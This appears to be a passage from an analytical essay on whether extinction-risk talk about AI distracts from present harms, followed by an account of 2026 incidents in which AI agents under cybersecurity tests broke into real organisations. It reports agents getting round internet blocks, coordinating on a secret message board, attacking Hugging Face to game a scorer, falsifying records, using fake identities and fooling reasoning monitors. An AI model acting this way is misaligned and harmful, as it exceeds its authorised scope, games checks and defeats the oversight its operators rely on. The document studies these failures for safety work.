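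In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but find that extreme positions weaken the governance of AI. Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the Lords' view but objects that neither side of this debate adequately describes the harm AI could do in poorer countries. Kenya, for instance, had serious trouble with online misinformation before large language models existed.

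### What people worry about after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

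They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The third experiment asked about all three.

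The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
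| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
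| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, mostly by too little to distinguish from chance. The other fell by 0.42 points, in the second experiment, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop, and its results make a real drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But it had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

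Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

These experiments measured opinions after a single reading of five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. They also added headlines without taking any away. Newspapers have limited space, so an article about extinction may replace one about a faulty benefits algorithm and leave readers unaware of the problem. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes described the results more cautiously than her paper's title does. She said that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

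In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, the philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) make a version of the charge that these results barely address. They draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one thing leaves less for others. Some threats get more than their share because they are charismatic. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça argue that a hostile superintelligence like Skynet in the *Terminator* films similarly draws worry away from climate change, though they don't claim that it also draws worry away from biased software.

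Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons, such as a gripping film. They count ChatGPT's abilities as evidence, but not Skynet. The distinction is useful, but it can't show that people worry too much about superintelligence. That would require an estimate of how much worry the danger deserves, which they say they don't offer. They also say that a film can correct a shortage of worry.

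Talk of extinction probably doesn't make people care less about AI's present harms, at least for Americans reading the news. Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once argued that it does, but has publicly said he was mistaken.

### Which warnings move people to act

People who care about a problem don't always act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The study tested 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, so they saw each message about three times.

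Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and its best placing in any age group was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

The people who ran this test work for advocacy and campaign organisations. They believe AI could cause human extinction, and they want the public to demand rules that would reduce the risk. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they expect that to create more pressure for such rules. Campaigners worried about extinction would then be drawing attention towards present harms, which is almost the reverse of the distraction charge.

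The method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been very persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample of what people could say about a theme, and a single sentence about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

The ranking may already be out of date. The test took place in October 2025. Less than a year later, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. Millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. The subject clearly can hold public attention, though reading a post takes less effort than writing to a representative.

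### Whether money and laws go to the wrong problems

O'Sullivan thinks political effort has focused on speculative future systems. One of his examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Swoboda and colleagues cite the same order as evidence against the charge of distraction, because it dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. If O'Sullivan is right about where the strongest duties fell, that matters more than which topics the order covered, because companies only have to act on the duties. But strict rules for large models don't show that anyone gave up rules for present uses of AI, such as warehouse software, to get them.

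His British example is weaker. He says the mandate of the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute centres on extreme, hypothetical risks. But the institute's priorities include fraud and child sexual abuse, so it dropped bias mainly in favour of other present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. He objected that the vetoed bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. This shows that politicians could hear a great deal about extinction and still legislate about something else. The example is less representative now that California has proposed emergency shutdowns for AI laboratories.

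O'Sullivan argues that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have paid for much research on AI safety, and that young researchers follow the funding and prestige. That is plausible, since someone writing a doctoral thesis on superintelligence isn't writing one on algorithmic management. But organisations that work on present harms kept their funding after the alarm of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Gebru's research institute also got a larger annual grant from the foundation that month.

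The grants make an immediate collapse in funding hard to believe, but they can't show what the groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Foundations also plan months ahead, so decisions in August 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported, though they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to reduce existential risk. They are also not all disinterested, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

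Attention to one danger can also help with another. Narayanan thinks that the AI ethics and AI safety communities have each benefited from the other's political efforts, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. A rule that lets inspectors into an AI company could help both, if the inspectors are allowed to look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, still leaves open the question of how talk of superintelligence affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The American bills of late 2026 on dangerous models are a chance to look for such a gap. Congress has limited time, and bills on workplace monitoring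 may wait if it takes up licences for advanced models. But the delay would be evidence of distraction only if Congress would otherwise have considered the monitoring bills. The claim that talk of superintelligence diverts money and lawmaking is therefore unproven, though more plausible than the claim that it diverts public concern, because budgets and legislative timetables have firmer limits than people's capacity to worry.

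### What the companies gain

According to O'Sullivan, AI companies tell people that their products could kill them because this makes the companies seem indispensable. A company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can justify an enormous valuation without steady profits, and if it also claims to be more responsible than its rivals, it can ask governments to let it continue. When he wrote, some estimates valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it.

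Swoboda and colleagues doubt that fear of AI attracted the investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and the resulting rush of development alarmed people. Executives in dangerous industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers. In 2024 whistleblowers also alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted to cause as much alarm as possible. This last point isn't decisive, because a company could welcome vague talk about future machines and still want to suppress a specific complaint about its own systems.

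Investors presumably pay more for a company with powerful machines, but the prospect of losing control of those machines is a reason to pay less. So a company gains most from warnings that make its machines sound powerful and itself sound able to manage them, and much less from warnings that nobody can manage them.

The rules that followed the warnings give critics some support. The White House Accord is voluntary, and the companies will write its minimum standards, which is close to the self-regulation that critics feared. But the warnings have also led to bills that would put government evaluators inside the companies or ban superintelligence. Even strict rules could favour large companies, since a licence that OpenAI can easily afford might keep out a smaller competitor.

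Companies have also found it useful to argue that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, contrasted doomsday scenarios with immediate and tangible risks at the time of Britain's AI summit in 2023. A company that wants to build more capable models has a reason to prefer that regulators focus on something other than the dangers of such models. We therefore can't judge which side is right by looking at who benefits.

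Price makes a related point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the people who dismissed the danger had an interest in the launch. Engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's booster seals warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven astronauts died. Some of those who warn about AI, by contrast, have given up jobs they could have profited from, including Coxon at Anthropic and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 partly to criticise the industry freely.

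Critics who say that warnings about superintelligence benefit AI companies are therefore partly right. The companies have gained standing from these warnings, and the American government has so far asked little of them in return. That is a good reason to have outsiders check what the companies say about their own models, but it is poor evidence that the companies invented the danger.

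## Are near-term security and loss of control still separate problems?

Ranking near-term security against loss of control makes sense only if the two are separate problems. Several writers had questioned that separation for years before the summer of 2026, when AI agents in cybersecurity tests broke into the computer systems of real organisations. The break-ins were both cyberattacks and failures by people to constrain an AI system.

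### Earlier attempts to join the two agendas

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were arguing about the wrong thing. He suggested that experts should instead divide over whether to pursue AI for intellectual reasons or to benefit society, which would make many presentists and futurists allies.

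*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that people were mistaken to treat privacy and algorithmic bias as unconnected with the risks of broadly superhuman machines. One connection is that early decisions last. For example, a regulator that wins the right to inspect hiring software may find it easier to win the same right over a far more capable system later.

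Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" AI. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they found that people who argue in these terms may be disagreeing about timescales, how capable the systems will be, or values and facts. These don't always go together. For example, someone can expect superhuman machines within five years and worry mainly about their effect on wages.

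Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, people focused on near-term risks and people focused on long-term risks might both support inspections of AI companies. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, asked both groups to assess particular risks separately from the politics of risk. They warned that otherwise neither near-term nor long-term risks might be managed.

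All these writers were asking two groups to cooperate on two sets of dangers, but in 2026 the same events concerned both groups.

### The incidents of 2026

In early July OpenAI started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, most of which it intended to work alone and offline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

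In July OpenAI explained that the agents had expected Hugging Face to hold solutions to the test. According to METR, though, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours, but they expected an automated scorer to reject any answer they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had reached its answer, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

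OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Meta also said one of its models had hacked real systems before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

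The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including an attempt to get malicious code past a maintainer using fake identities. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts aren't a reliable comparison of the two models because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

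| Who ran the test | Internet access | What the agents did | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own network | About 700 agents, working together |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Broke into outside systems in four incidents | 7 runs, one agent in each |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Tried to deceive or attack real people and organisations | 10 of 122 runs |

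### Faulty containment, or agents that went too far?

In July Anthropic blamed its incidents on faulty containment. It called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had attacked what their prompts described as a simulation. A sealed test would have prevented the harm. OpenAI's record also gives this reading some support. A team there noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised a second alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

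Other evidence suggests that the systems exceeded the scope their operators had authorised. METR examined 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. No barrier failed at AISI, since the institute had opened the connection itself, but some of its agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

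It is hard to say that a system exceeded its scope if nobody set one. Anthropic's prompts put no limits on where Claude could look, and AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone. A human tester would have understood that without being told, which is a reason to call the behaviour misaligned. But neither Anthropic nor AISI can point to an instruction that the models broke. OpenAI can, because its instructions allowed only one way of solving each task.

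OpenAI now blames both its safeguards and its models, which fits the facts of that case well. The break-in required both to fail. Better barriers would have prevented it, and so would agents that stayed within their task. Security engineers and alignment researchers can therefore both correctly say that their own measures would have worked.

Researchers can distinguish between the explanations by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this by editing what its models had seen and rerunning them from points in the original records. Clearer signs that the internet was real mostly didn't stop Mythos 5, which suggests it hadn't attacked only because it took the internet for a simulation. It acknowledged more possible harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once it saw clues that nobody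 had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the real incident, but it kept going in most of the reruns.

After these tests, Anthropic gave up its July explanation. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5, for instance, had treated the date on the computers, 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged the scene.

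The tasks also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's test, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents seem much more likely to look for unacceptable ways to succeed when they have no approved way to give up. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task and stop.

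The setting also mattered. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But rare behaviour still matters when many agents run at once. In July, a single agent started the message board that the others joined.

The most useful evidence would come from the models' training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy addresses that cause. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed off-limits systems and sent unauthorised messages during a training run that contributed to its research model. It also found that training had rewarded some of the probing. Stronger barriers wouldn't remove a habit learned in training. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased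 reasoning, which did not become more common during the training runs the company checked.

So "both" is the best-supported answer, though the mix varies from case to case. Anthropic's incidents needed an open connection, AISI's involved no breach of containment, and OpenAI's agents defeated barriers that the company had tested.

### What the incidents can show about a superintelligence

None of these systems was a superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, but less good at working out whether they needed to. They spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never installed, got in one another's way, and ignored requests to pause.

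The incidents support part of the argument for instrumental convergence. The agents' final goal, passing a test, was small and harmless, yet they collected passwords, computing power and control over other machines to achieve it. Thorstad and others had doubted that systems would go this far to acquire things useful to their goals. But training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so the agents may have been repeating what had worked before rather than working out a plan from their goal.

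Self-preservation fits the thesis less well. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task so that the others could learn about the scorer, which an agent that valued its own survival or score above everything else would not have done. Bostrom's version of the thesis can accommodate this, because he expected agents to preserve themselves only when that served their goals, and these agents had partly adopted the group's goals. This makes self-preservation harder to predict for a large collection of copies than for a single machine.

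The agents also did not appear to be plotting against people. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the inquiry, wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They falsified parts of their own records in at least 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, but they did so to fool the automated scorer. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task in its incidents. The evidence from 2026 therefore gives little direct support to the fear that a machine would pursue large aims of its own over many years.

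People also kept control of nearly everything else. Chin and colleagues observe that control exists at different levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. OpenAI lost control of a research cluster for a time, but it could still shut the agents down and lock the model away. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and cut off access before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. At AISI, a human maintainer read the malicious code and rejected it. With a superintelligence, people might lose control at the higher levels too, but we can't tell from these cases whether they would.

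Greater intelligence could even make such incidents less visible. A smarter agent might have realised that the scorer didn't check its methods, submitted the forged answer on the first day, and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would have recorded a success and the public would have seen no break-in, though the agent would have been just as willing to cheat.

It is also unclear whether newer models are less likely to cause harm. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Both newer models first correctly labeled the environment as simulated, so the lower rate may not hold for a real target.

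### Pauses and the argument over pace

The developers first responded by pausing some of their work. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

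On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed about pace and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

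Eight days after the essay, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The incident was much milder than the July break-in and OpenAI reacted much faster, so the new monitoring probably helped. But the incident came less than a month after the company described its improved isolation, which suggests that a few weeks of repairs weren't enough.

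OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding back a model for this reason suggests that OpenAI saw the problem as more than containment.

How long a pause should last depends on what went wrong. If the barriers were at fault, developers can stop for a few weeks, fix them and resume. If training produces systems that disregard their limits, the pause should last until somebody knows how to prevent that, and nobody can say when that will be. People who interpret the incidents differently can all support isolation and monitoring under an agreement of the kind Stix and Maas proposed, but that agreement won't cover when to restart, because they will disagree about it.

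Since October, the two problems have increasingly been treated together. In November, when Anthropic delayed its next flagship model, it requested a law that would require tests for both. That month, TVW's coverage of Scher's warnings about superintelligence also mentioned the summer's break-ins.

These pauses still have a weakness as a model for handling stronger systems, because each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. That worked while stopping meant a delay of a few weeks and rivals were pausing too. The decision would be harder for a company that believed it was a month ahead of everyone else.

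### What security practice can carry over

Isolation is useful whatever a system's goals are, so it is valuable when nobody can check them. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. That would apply even more strongly to a superintelligence. But OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and a more capable system would presumably find more of them, so isolation can delay an escape but can't guarantee safety.

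Monitoring gives people a chance to intervene. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

That rule may be hard to keep at a large scale. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and ten go badly wrong. Its monitor catches all ten but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. At half an hour per alarm, checking them would take about 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. OpenAI hopes eventually to automate shutdowns for severe cases, which would mean relying on one machine to stop another.

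Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being honest. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. The agents in OpenAI's test tried to falsify records of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. A stronger system might not make the same assumption.

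Outside audits can catch what a company misses. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have found the incidents. METR's three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report, though METR said that every important omission was explained. Anthropic has promised METR broader access, initially for eight weeks.

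The records in the OpenAI case were too long for people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out. Auditors of a more capable system would have to rely on machines even more and be even less able to check the machines' work.

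Security practice also reveals little about a system's goals. An agent that doesn't escape a sealed test may have no wish to leave, or it may be waiting for a better chance. Anthropic studied the activity inside its models for signs that they didn't believe their own explanations, but the results were only weakly suggestive.

Deciding who has authority over AI agents is a separate difficulty. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to harm a real company. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Another time, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence for consent. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but somebody first has to decide whose instructions count. That is a matter of policy in a company's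 test, but it would be a political question about who should be in charge if a machine's actions affected everyone.

Responsibility was already unclear in the summer's simpler cases. In Anthropic's incidents, one firm had built the test, another had written the prompt and trained the model, and the model had chosen the targets. AISI's agents ran on models from two American companies, and AISI chose to run them with some safety filters off. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as though it alone were responsible. That was decent, but it creates no duty to the organisations its models attacked. The White House Accord is voluntary and gives future victims no new right to compensation.
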